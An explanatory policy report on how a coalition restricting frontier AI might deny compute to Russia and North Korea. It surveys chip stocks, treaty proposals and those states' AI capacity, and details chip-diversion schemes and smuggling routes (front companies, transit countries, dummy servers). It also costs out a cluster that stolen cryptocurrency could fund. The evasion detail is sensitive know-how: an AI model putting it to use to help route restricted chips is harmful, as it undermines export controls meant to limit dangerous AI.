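# Keeping frontier AI from states outside a restricting coalition: Russia, North Korea, diverted chips and enforcement

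## What would a coalition restrict, and why does it matter who stays out?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of training their successors. Most of these models come from companies in the United States, and most of the rest come from China. Some researchers think the next generations will be dangerous enough that governments should restrict them. Some have drafted plans for a coalition of states, usually led by the United States and China, to limit the largest training projects and control the chips they need. No such coalition exists as of December 2026. Its designers would have to decide how to handle states that refuse to join. Russia and North Korea are the hard cases because both have nuclear weapons and long experience evading sanctions.

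### Chips, and the few firms that make them

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Our World in Data, a statistics website, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about 940 septillion calculations (9.4 × 10²⁶), the highest estimate for any notable model. Since 2010, training runs for such models have become about 4.3 times larger each year. Ordinary processors are far too slow for training on this scale, so developers link tens of thousands of specialised AI chips in one data centre. Running a finished model (inference) also takes chips, but a single user's requests occupy only a few.

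Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define one H100e as 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. They calculate that 16 such chips, working with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. On the same assumptions, training GPT-6 Astra would take those 16 chips almost 1,900 years and a cluster of 100,000 under four months. The unit does not account for memory or networking, and it is a better guide to training than to inference, where performance can improve much faster than raw speed.

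Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips, so the research organisation Epoch AI estimates the stock from company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) put it at around 20 million in May. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, and You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held, the total passed 30 million before the end of 2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that some 60 giant data centres represent 12 million H100e, or 27 per cent of deployed compute. Those figures imply a total of about 44 million, but that estimate is unreliable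 because the 12 million includes sites still under construction.

The chips are very unevenly spread. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of global compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. A single leading developer can hold a large share, and Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 to 2.5 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Supply is tight even for buyers who face no legal restrictions, because demand for what the models produce is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, as Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?*.

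Chips are attractive to anyone who wants to control AI because so few firms can make them. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, and a fabrication plant prints the circuits on silicon wafers. For the most advanced processors, that plant nearly always belongs to TSMC in Taiwan, which has around 90 per cent of the market according to Scher and colleagues. Most AI chips come from one family of TSMC's processes, which probably only two or three plants run. TSMC prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands builds. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that supply it with data, and two or three companies dominate that market. The chips are then packaged, tested and assembled into servers.

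Chip design is the weakest point of control in the supply chain. Google, Amazon and AMD sell or use AI chips of their own, and so does Huawei in China, where the manufacturer SMIC runs advanced plants outside the TSMC system. China's chipmakers still depend on foreign equipment. IFP, the Institute for Progress in Washington, wants the United States to bar all exports to China of deep ultraviolet immersion machines, an older kind of lithography tool, and to enforce its controls on high-bandwidth memory more tightly. A coalition would cover both the Chinese and Western supply chains if China joined, but would otherwise have to contend with a second source of chips.

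### Three proposals

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Its nonproliferation part relies on an interest that the great powers share, though they are rivals in most other respects, in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states. Washington and Moscow had a similar shared interest in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The plan needs no new treaty organisation. It would deny outsiders chips and model weights through export licensing and tracking for high-end chips and tight security around the weights. It also calls for safeguards inside the models. The same strategy includes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

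The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, published in November 2025, goes much further. It aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. Under the draft, the United States and China form the initial executive council, each with a veto, and every other state may join. Members ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-6 Astra took, and inspectors must approve any run above 10²². Every cluster of more than 16 H100e, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, must be kept in a monitored facility. Members also restrict research that would make training more efficient. A state outside the agreement is barred by default from buying chips or the machines that make them, and as a last resort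 it faces sabotage or attack if it tries to build superintelligence.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in July 2026, presents its recommendations as a story about the next fourteen years. Scott Alexander, who wrote part of it, summarises the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Companies keep building better models under a ceiling that both governments raise together, until development pauses in the mid-2030s with models about as capable as the most gifted humans. Other countries join later with little say, accepting the rules in return for data centres on their soil, access to the models and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls their inclusion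 a "nice gesture" because, he argues, no other country can do much with AI.

MIRI's researchers take nearly the opposite view of outsiders. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries agreed to pause without worldwide enforcement, they expect the pact would fail when the next most advanced country caught up, probably within a couple of years. The disagreement comes partly from differences between the plans. In Plan A, the coalition keeps advancing for most of a decade, so an outside state has to catch up with improving AI using a small fraction of the chips. MIRI's draft holds the permitted frontier fixed, well below the models of 2026, so an outsider with enough hardware can get ahead by continuing development, and it can gain more the longer and stricter the halt is.

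As the stock of chips grows under Plan A, even a small percentage leak could become large. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) reports that the plan would allow up to 100 billion H100e for the most closely monitored kind of inference. The stock may never approach that limit, but if it did, a leak of one chip in ten thousand would amount to 10 million H100e, half the world total in May 2026. Scher and colleagues argue that danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share. The critique's main complaint is that the plan lets either power destroy the other's data centres if the deal breaks down, but sets no procedure for deciding what counts as a breach. One of the scenario's authors replied that governments would have to "muddle through" case by case and that this would still improve on the present. That may be true, but two powers with no agreed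 test for each other's conduct would also struggle to agree that a third had gone too far.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a milder scheme, a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. A government that regulated to the common standard could then keep importing chips without joining a coalition.

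### Two different dangers

A state outside the coalition might use an existing capable model to do harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or designing biological weapons. Or it might build superintelligence while everyone else held back. The proposals often treat these two risks together, although they require different limits.

Misuse takes few chips. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. No limit on training runs would have prevented this, because the model was already trained and its weights were public. To reduce misuse, a coalition would have to limit how companies guard their models' weights, which models they release openly, and whom they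 accept as customers, and it would have to do so before a model spreads. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using weights already released, and their draft is meant only to prevent large-scale retraining of such models.

Building a new frontier model is a far bigger undertaking, and limits on chips and training are most likely to work here. The state needs a large cluster, enough electricity to run it and people who know how to use it, and a coalition can try to deny it these things or at least notice when it acquires them. People disagree about how much weight to give this danger. MIRI holds that superintelligence built by present methods would probably cause human extinction, whoever built it, so one success anywhere would be a catastrophe. A reader who finds that unlikely, or thinks superintelligence is distant, has much less reason to support a worldwide regime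 backed by military force, and may conclude that export controls and good security at the leading companies are enough.

The two dangers are no longer separate once existing models can do AI research, because a state could then improve its AI by running a copied model, without a giant training run at the start. Scher and colleagues accept that controls would then have to cover inference too. They judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously have this ability. Models have advanced a good deal since, so a coalition formed now could rely less on the distinction between the two dangers than its designers hoped.

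### What the law already forbids

American and European law already bars Russia and North Korea from much of what these plans would deny them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), American rules barred Russia and other arms-embargoed countries from receiving US chips even before the Biden administration wrote its worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. The Trump administration withdrew that scheme in May 2025, but the older ban on Russia remained in force. The ban also covers goods that foreign plants make with American technology, including many chips. American law requires a licence to export almost anything except food and medicine to North Korea. The European Union bans the sale of advanced semiconductors to Russia under its 2014 sanctions regulation, which it has tightened many times since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It also bans electronics exports to North Korea,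 in line with UN Security Council Resolution 2397 of 2017, which covers electrical equipment and machinery in general.

That resolution also binds China and Russia, at least on paper. No UN resolution bars chip sales to Russia, and China has not joined the Western sanctions. For Russia, then, the main thing a coalition would add to current law is China's participation.

### How far chips resemble fissile material

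Nearly every proposal borrows from nuclear arms control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 lets states have civil nuclear technology if they forgo weapons and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It relies mainly on controlling physical material. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can measure and seal. AI chips share some of these properties. A frontier project needs many of them, very few plants can produce them, and a new maker would need years to copy the supply chain. Suppliers can therefore agree whom to refuse, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does for reactor and enrichment technology. There is also a precedent for Taiwan, which is not an NPT member but accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the United States.

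Chips are less like nuclear material when it comes to how much a state needs. For decades the IAEA has treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a state to make a bomb, and that amount stays fairly steady because it depends on physics. The number of chips needed for a given AI capability, however, keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation required drops threefold each year as methods improve. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years. Their proposed ban on efficiency research is meant to slow this trend, but it would be even harder to enforce outside the coalition.

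Companies also sell chips by the million to customers with lawful uses, and chips give off no radiation for a detector to pick up. A user in one country can rent chips in another over the internet, but nobody can use uranium that way. The finished product differs most, because a thief can copy a model's weights and get the whole model while the owner still has it. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement acknowledges that software is "considerably harder to monitor and regulate than nukes", and gives this as the reason for concentrating on hardware.

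In one respect, AI chips are easier to restrict than plutonium, which keeps for thousands of years. A chip works for only a few years, and newer models outclass it even sooner. A state that obtained a stock of chips would have to keep acquiring more to stay near the frontier, and each purchase would give the coalition another chance to stop it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 parties, and without it far more states would probably have built the bomb. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed and acquired weapons, and North Korea joined, withdrew and tested. The world has so far lived with these four exceptions, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, it could not survive even one exception to a restriction on building it.

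## What AI capability do Russia and North Korea have, and what do they lack?

Russia has AI companies, a few supercomputers and its own large language models. North Korea has almost no known AI hardware, though it has some of the world's most successful cryptocurrency thieves. Neither country has nearly enough chips to train a frontier model.

### Russia's chips and data centres

Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, trains its models on three supercomputers, Chervonenkis, Lyapunov and Galushkin. They had about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips in total when they entered the Top500 ranking of supercomputers in November 2021. An A100 is a little under a third as fast as an H100, so the three machines came to roughly 1,200 H100e. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100e, which would make Yandex's share about 0.007 per cent. Chervonenkis ranked 19th before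 the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia's supercomputers have since dropped out of the top hundred, according to 虎嗅网's *消失的大国* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site.

Russian companies have bought more chips since 2021, but there is no reliable public count. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) cites figures from the firm Kodik showing that thousands of AI servers reached Russia without the manufacturers' consent in 2024, but only dozens in 2026. If 5,000 servers arrived in 2024 with eight H100s each, they would have added 40,000 H100e, only about 0.2 per cent of the world total. The real addition was probably much smaller, because many Russian buyers use weaker hardware. bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026) describes a survey in which the most common AI processor among Russian companies was Nvidia's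 A4000, a card for office workstations.

Whether this hardware is dangerous depends on where a coalition sets its limits. At half their peak speed, Yandex's three supercomputers would take about 50 years to do the calculations that went into GPT-6 Astra. But one of the three, Chervonenkis, could by itself pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft agreement in about seven weeks.

Some of these machines may no longer work. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's six data centres. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that two of the three sites house all the company's AI supercomputers, and that Yandex has not disclosed whether the strikes damaged them. Computing specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) thought fire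 and smoke had probably damaged all three sites. They expected cleaning to take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years. *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (Euronews, 2026) reports that drones also hit a server farm of the social network VKontakte and a data centre belonging to Sber, the state-controlled bank that is Yandex's main rival in AI. Russia may well end 2026 with less AI compute than it started with, while the world's stock roughly doubled.

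The strikes also give a rough idea of how small Russia's data centre industry is. The three Yandex sites together had a capacity of about 115 megawatts (MW). The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) puts the facilities hit in October at roughly 11 per cent of Russia's data centre capacity. If the Yandex sites made up most of that, all the country's data centres can draw little more than 1,000 MW, and most of them do ordinary computing. For comparison, xAI's Colossus, a single cluster in Tennessee, needed about 300 MW in March 2025, according to Pilz, Sanders and colleagues' *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

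Russia generates around 1,200 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of more than 130,000 MW, so it could in principle power several such clusters. But its AI companies struggle to get enough electricity, probably because they lack grid connections and money for construction. TechCentral.ie reports that Russia has 128 data centre projects in planning but only 42 under construction, and that active construction fell by more than 41 per cent between May 2023 and May 2026.

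Russian factories cannot make up for the missing chips. They can mass-produce only chips with features of 90 to 180 nanometres, according to 虎嗅网. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, the leading AI companies use chips of the 3-nanometre generation, while Russia's industrial plan aims to make 28-nanometre chips, a technology from 2011, by 2030.

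### Russian models

Sber released its flagship model, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, in July 2026, and anyone may download the weights. By Sber's own test results, in *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the model averages 60.1 over fifteen tests, almost level with the 61.0 of DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model repairs real software faults, GigaChat scored 42.6 per cent and DeepSeek 44.8. Sber's previous flagship scored only 8.6. On Terminal-Bench 2, which sets longer tasks at a computer's command line, GigaChat scored 13.5 per cent and DeepSeek 29.2. That gap matters more than the average because hacking and automated AI research both depend on this kind of work.

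Sber has an interest in good scores. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 417*, found the results for earlier GigaChat models hard to believe because the open version scored 0.378 on one coding test and the closed version scored 0.87. But outsiders can check the new model, since its weights are public.

Sber has probably already trained a model that MIRI's draft would forbid. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). Sber's GigaChat 3.5 Ultra uses 28 billion parameters at a time, so it would have reached the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations after about six trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3, a model of similar design, on nearly 15 trillion.

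Estimates of how far Russia lags differ widely. Herman Gref, who runs Sber, said in September 2026 that Russian models were about half a year behind Chinese ones and that China was about as far behind the United States, which implies that Russia is about a year behind the American frontier. He mainly blamed a shortage of compute, according to Компьютерра's *Российским ИИ-моделям не хватает вычислительных мощностей для конкуренции с Китаем* (2026), because Chinese developers have enough to run many more experiments in parallel. The Jamestown Foundation puts Russia's lag at three to five years. Sber's results fit the shorter estimate fairly well for answering questions, but much less well for long tasks that a model carries out alone.

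Russia can use better models than it can build, because many of its companies use foreign ones. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that Yandex's own models processed only 54 per cent of the text on its platform for business customers in the first half of 2026. Alibaba's Qwen processed 21.2 per cent, DeepSeek 13.5 per cent, and an open-weight OpenAI model most of the rest. Some Russian models are also partly foreign. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* says that T-Bank built its language models on Qwen. According to LLM Reference's *Alice AI Models by Yandex*, Yandex started its Alice AI model from open-source weights and then trained it further on its own data.

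### The war and the researchers who left

Russia's armed forces use AI in ways that need very little compute. Investigators have found smuggled Nvidia products, including Jetson modules (small computers for robots), in the wreckage of Russian drones and cruise missiles that struck Ukraine (Morales, 2026, *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia*). The analyst Samuel Bendett says in World Finance's *Russia’s other AI war* that Russia "loves NVIDIA microchips and depends on them for military-related AI applications". A drone that recognises its own target needs one small module on board. Limits on large training clusters would hardly affect such weapons, and Russia's skill with these weapons is poor evidence that it could build a frontier model.

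Russia still trains excellent mathematicians and programmers, but many of them work abroad. Russia.Post describes an emigration of scholars and IT specialists after the invasion of Ukraine. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, gives the example of Nebius, which Yandex's founder Arkady Volozh set up in the Netherlands. Nebius has a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI compute. Kiselev argues that no company based in Russia could have won that contract, partly because of sanctions and partly because no global corporation wants Russian state agencies to see its clients' data.

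Gref and Kiselev disagree about what holds Russia back, and a coalition would need to know which of them is right. If the main problem is compute, as Gref says, a large delivery of Chinese chips could bring Russia close to the frontier within a year or two. If it is weak property rights and unchecked political power, as Kiselev says, the same delivery would achieve much less. The state could probably force through one large project anyway, as the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons, but money would be a constraint. CNews' *Российский ИИ-рынок только начинает разгоняться, но уже превысил 316 миллиардов* (2026) values Russia's entire AI market in 2025 at 316 billion roubles, or about $4 billion, which is less than the $7 billion cost of the hardware in Colossus.

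### North Korea

Far less is public about North Korea's AI work. Hyuk Kim surveyed the country's published research for the website 38 North in 2024 and found papers on recognising face masks, monitoring nuclear reactors and simulating battles, some of them written with scholars in China. Training systems of this kind takes only a few chips. The country does produce able programmers. A team from Kim Chaek University of Technology in Pyongyang came eighth in the 2019 finals of the main international programming contest for universities.

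The state uses much of this talent to earn foreign currency. Thousands of North Koreans, many of them living in China or Russia, work remotely for foreign companies under false identities. UN investigators estimated in 2024 that these workers earned between $250 million and $600 million a year. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers with little English and little programming skill had used its Claude models to pass job interviews and do the work, including at large American technology companies.

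Hacking brings in far more. Suspected North Korean thefts have cost cryptocurrency companies more than $13 billion since 2021, according to figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The average loss per attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026. In the largest theft, around 29 October 2026, hackers took more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames the North Korean group TraderTraitor, which it also blames for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. The Binance hackers then moved the money to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Tom Robinson of the analysis firm Elliptic thinks they used ordinary automation with human oversight, not an AI agent.

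Electricity is scarce in North Korea, and power cuts are common. South Korea's statistics office has estimated the North's recent output at about 25 TWh a year, roughly a fiftieth of Russia's. That is an average of about 2,850 MW for 26 million people.

### How many chips would $6.3 billion buy?

The Binance theft helps test how far money alone could take a state like North Korea. In March 2025, Colossus held 200,000 Nvidia chips, all H100s or H200s, which have the same processing speed. Its hardware cost about $7 billion, or $35,000 per H100e. Its power came to 300 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip, including cooling.

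At that price, $6.3 billion would buy 180,000 H100e, which would draw 270 MW, or about 9.5 per cent of North Korea's average electricity generation. The cluster would be nearly as large as Colossus, then the world's leading AI supercomputer. But it would have only 7 to 18 per cent of the compute that Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind had at the end of 2025, and about 1 per cent of the world total. If the seller charged a normal price for newer chips, the same money would buy more computing power. Pilz and colleagues' trends imply that the cost of a given amount of performance falls by about a quarter each year, which would raise the total to around 290,000 H100e by the end of 2026.

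North Korea could not spend all of the money on chips. Investigators and exchanges had frozen about $3 billion by early November. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor passes stolen funds almost at once to Chinese money launderers, who pay a lump sum or a percentage and then bear the risk of a freeze. North Korea may therefore have been paid for some of the frozen money, but launderers will pay less than face value because they carry that risk. The government also has other uses for the proceeds, above all its nuclear and missile programmes.

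North Korea would then have to find a seller for 180,000 chips, or 22,500 servers at eight chips each. No manufacturer could lawfully sell it any, and smugglers would charge a premium and deliver in small lots. It would also need buildings, cooling, backup power and engineers who have run large clusters before, and very few North Koreans can have done that.

The table below gives three versions of the calculation. The last assumes that launderers keep a fifth of the unfrozen $3.3 billion, that 30 per cent of the remainder goes on the site and its staff, and that smugglers charge twice the normal price. These assumptions are illustrative guesses. The final column shows how long each cluster, running at half its peak 8-bit speed, would take to match the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra.

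| Case | Money for hardware | H100e | Power | Share of North Korea's generation | Time to match GPT-6 Astra's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the stolen money, normal price | $6.3 billion | 180,000 | 270 MW | 9.5% | 2 months |
| Unfrozen money only, normal price | $3.3 billion | 94,000 | 141 MW | 5% | 4 months |
| After launderers, site costs and smugglers | $1.85 billion | 26,000 | 40 MW | 1.4% | 14 months |

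Even in the last case, North Korea would have slightly more AI chips than JUPITER, a German supercomputer with 23,536 H100-generation chips, according to State of AI's *Compute Index*. A single hydroelectric plant could supply the 40 MW, so electricity would not prevent the project, although an unreliable grid would make it harder. In theory, one theft could pay for a training run as large as the one that produced a leading model of 2026.

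Getting the hardware would be harder. A cluster of 26,000 chips needs about 3,300 servers. Kodik counted only dozens reaching Russia in 2026, and Russia has far more trade, more companies and longer borders than North Korea. North Korea would also need the expertise to use the servers. A leading laboratory runs thousands of smaller experiments before its final training run, and these require additional chips and experienced researchers. Training would take 14 months, on top of the time spent smuggling in the servers, and frontier training runs keep growing, so by the end North Korea would have matched only the scale of an old model.

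### Which danger could each state pose?

Both states could misuse AI now. Russian data centres already have good open-weight models. North Korea's hackers could download the same models, and its IT workers have also used commercial ones. Each browser attack by GLM 5.3 cost roughly $1,000, so North Korea, which steals billions, would run out of people to direct the attempts before it ran out of money. Russia has larger intelligence services and more compute, while North Korea has a clearer record of making money from hacking and less trade to lose if it is caught.

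Neither country could win a race to superintelligence at the end of 2026. Under a plan like *AI 2040*, Russia would probably fall further behind each year, and North Korea would not be a serious competitor. A long halt at MIRI's limit would change Russia's position, because its existing machines can already exceed that limit. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, 1,200 H100e could do five years from now what roughly 290,000 can do today. Progress would probably be slower than that, since most of the research behind the trend comes from countries that would have stopped. But a coalition that chose a halt would have to treat Russia as a possible rival from the first day, and keep count of clusters that would be too small to matter under a plan like *AI 2040*.

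Chinese policy could change Russia's prospects fastest. Epoch AI attributes all of Huawei's AI chips to customers in China because it has found no evidence of significant sales abroad. If China stayed out of the coalition, or joined and cheated, it could send Russia more compute in one delivery than Russia has gathered since 2021. North Korea would need more outside help than Russia: tens of thousands of chips, experienced engineers, and perhaps a site in another country with steadier power. Models that can do AI research would help both states by partly replacing the researchers whom Russia has lost and North Korea never had.

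## How do embargoed chips reach Russia and other states?

Manufacturers may not sell advanced AI chips to Russia or North Korea, so buyers there depend mainly on diversion, in which someone buys the chips through apparently lawful channels and sends them on to a forbidden user or country. Unlike a theft victim, the manufacturer gets paid and may never learn where the chips went.

### How diversion works

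Diversion starts with a buyer the supplier can legally sell to, such as a cloud company or an electronics trader in a country under no embargo. The buyer may be a front company that exists only to place the order, or a real business that orders more than it can use. It signs papers stating who will use the chips and where. The chips then go to a transit country, where a broker finds customers and arranges the next shipment, perhaps through several more companies. The final user pays for all of this, and smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

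Each of these stages offers a chance to detect the scheme. A supplier can ask why a new company with a small office needs a thousand servers. Customs officers can open the crates, and inspectors can visit the data centre named in the papers and count the machines. After that, investigators have to work from trade records, brokers' advertisements or the wreckage of a missile. They uncovered most known cases after many of the chips had already gone.

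### Shipments to Russia

In an investigation published on 5 December 2026, Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, examined customs records from February 2022 onwards and found that more than 300 companies had sold Russian buyers at least $108 million worth of Nvidia goods (Petryszyn, *Rosja kupiła sprzęt NVIDII za ponad 100 mln euro mimo sankcji*, 2026). Most of the goods were already under American or European sanctions when they shipped. The sellers were in China, Thailand, Serbia, the United Arab Emirates and Finland, among other places, and most appear in the records only once (TechSpot, *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia*, 2026).

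That is about $360,000 per seller, not much more than the price of one server with eight H100s. Nearly 80 of the companies have appeared on sanctions lists, but sanctioning a company does little to stop the next shipment if the organisers can send it through a new one.

Luminor, one of the Finnish sellers, supplied Nvidia chips at least once to Mayak, a St Petersburg company under EU sanctions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*. The papers list another Finnish company, Finnlife, as the logistics intermediary for a shipment of Nvidia equipment from Türkiye to Mayak. Finnlife's owner says that customs authorities cleared all its shipments and that it broke no sanctions. The Finnish authorities acted against Luminor's chief executive, Gabriel Temin, only after his exports had left. In March 2024 a court gave him a suspended sentence in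 a case about drones and other goods with military uses, The Moscow Times (2024) reported. Temin denied the charges. The court accepted that the goods had gone through Russia but found too little evidence that they had stayed there, so even a successful prosecution may not identify the final user.

Nvidia's products differ in how useful they are to an AI programme. A coalition would care most about data-centre chips such as the H100, H200 and B300, which are designed to work together by the thousand. Gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 can run a modest model or train a small one, but they lack the fast links that join data-centre chips into a large cluster. The Jetson modules found in Russian weapons are weaker still. Ukrainian investigators dated one, from an S-71M cruise missile, to March 2025, three years after the invasion. Nvidia says it sells Jetsons to students, developers and start-ups,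 and no government could track every sale.

But if Russian buyers had spent the whole $108 million on H100s at about $30,000 each, they would have got at most 3,600. Those chips would have three times the compute of Yandex's three supercomputers and could pass the limit in MIRI's draft agreement in about three days, but they would need more than eight years to match the training compute of GPT-6 Astra. Newer chips offer more computing power per dollar, so the same money might have bought the equivalent of about 6,000 H100s. The real figure must be lower, because some of the money went on Jetsons and other small products, and smugglers charge a premium.

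### What customs records miss

That upper bound covers only what Yle found, and at least one documented flow was larger. In 2024, reporters learned that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia in five months, for around $300 million. TechSpot reports that 998 of them contained H100s. At roughly $270,000 a server, each probably held eight, which would make about 8,000 chips, more than twice the upper bound from Yle's total. Indian trade rules allowed the exports, so customs had no reason to stop them, and trade records revealed the shipments after the servers had left.

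Yle's total may be lower because a customs entry for a Dell server need not mention Nvidia. Importers can also describe goods vaguely or understate their value. Goods that enter the customs union Russia shares with Belarus and Kazakhstan can cross into Russia without a new customs declaration. The official figures can be very wrong. Russian customs recorded a 95 per cent fall in imports of Intel processors in 2024, yet one Russian computer maker, Rikor, said it had bought more than 120,000 processors that year, about 30 per cent more than the year before.

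WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* (Bethany Allen, November 2026) describes several Chinese companies that publicly offer restricted Nvidia chips to Russian customers, some of them for military use. In October, one reseller in Foshan advertised 80 servers with B300 chips. It said the servers were in Malaysia and would go to Russia through Hong Kong. At eight chips a server, that is 640 chips, or about 1,600 H100e if a B300 is as fast as the older B200. The advertisement therefore offered more compute than Yandex's three supercomputers had in total in 2021.

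The same company offered two servers with eight H200s each. Together, those 16 chips would form the largest cluster anyone could keep outside a monitored facility under MIRI's draft.

An advertisement does not prove that a reseller delivered the goods, because it may list goods it does not have. Trade data do show that the Foshan company has shipped semiconductors and servers to Russian firms within the past three years. The company also seems to take American rules seriously. When Washington began requiring licences for chip shipments to Malaysia and four other countries in November, the company warned customers that stock in Malaysia or Hong Kong was no longer guaranteed to be legal to re-export.

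Supplies may have tightened that month for another reason. RBC-Ukraine describes an investigation by the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus into shell companies that sent H100s and H200s to Russia through China. When a scandal broke over Nvidia's sales in Asia, the Chinese intermediaries ran short of chips and tried to order from an independent American company. It refused for fear of prosecution, a rare case of a supplier stopping a deal at the first stage.

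### Supermicro and Megaspeed

The two largest known cases concern China. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, and two other people linked to the American server maker Supermicro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) dates the scheme from around October 2023. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought far more servers than it could store or use, and brokers sent most of them on to China. Prosecutors say Sun and another man put labels from real servers on dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

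American officials put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian company long before the case became public, but the scheme had already moved many servers by then. According to the indictment, $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025 alone. Epoch AI estimates that the whole alleged scheme involved about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, and to obstructing justice. His co-defendant Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The court has moved Liaw's trial from November to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

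The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is much less settled. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since its founding in 2023, but that Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would come to around 111,000 H100 equivalents. They may have gone to China, or there may be an innocent explanation. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

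The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and American and Singaporean officials inspected it the same month. The Justice Department then took over with a criminal investigation. As of 11 November 2026, no charges had been reported against Megaspeed or Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

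Singapore's police investigated Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They found too little evidence of an offence but warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Inquiries into the company and six other people continue. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

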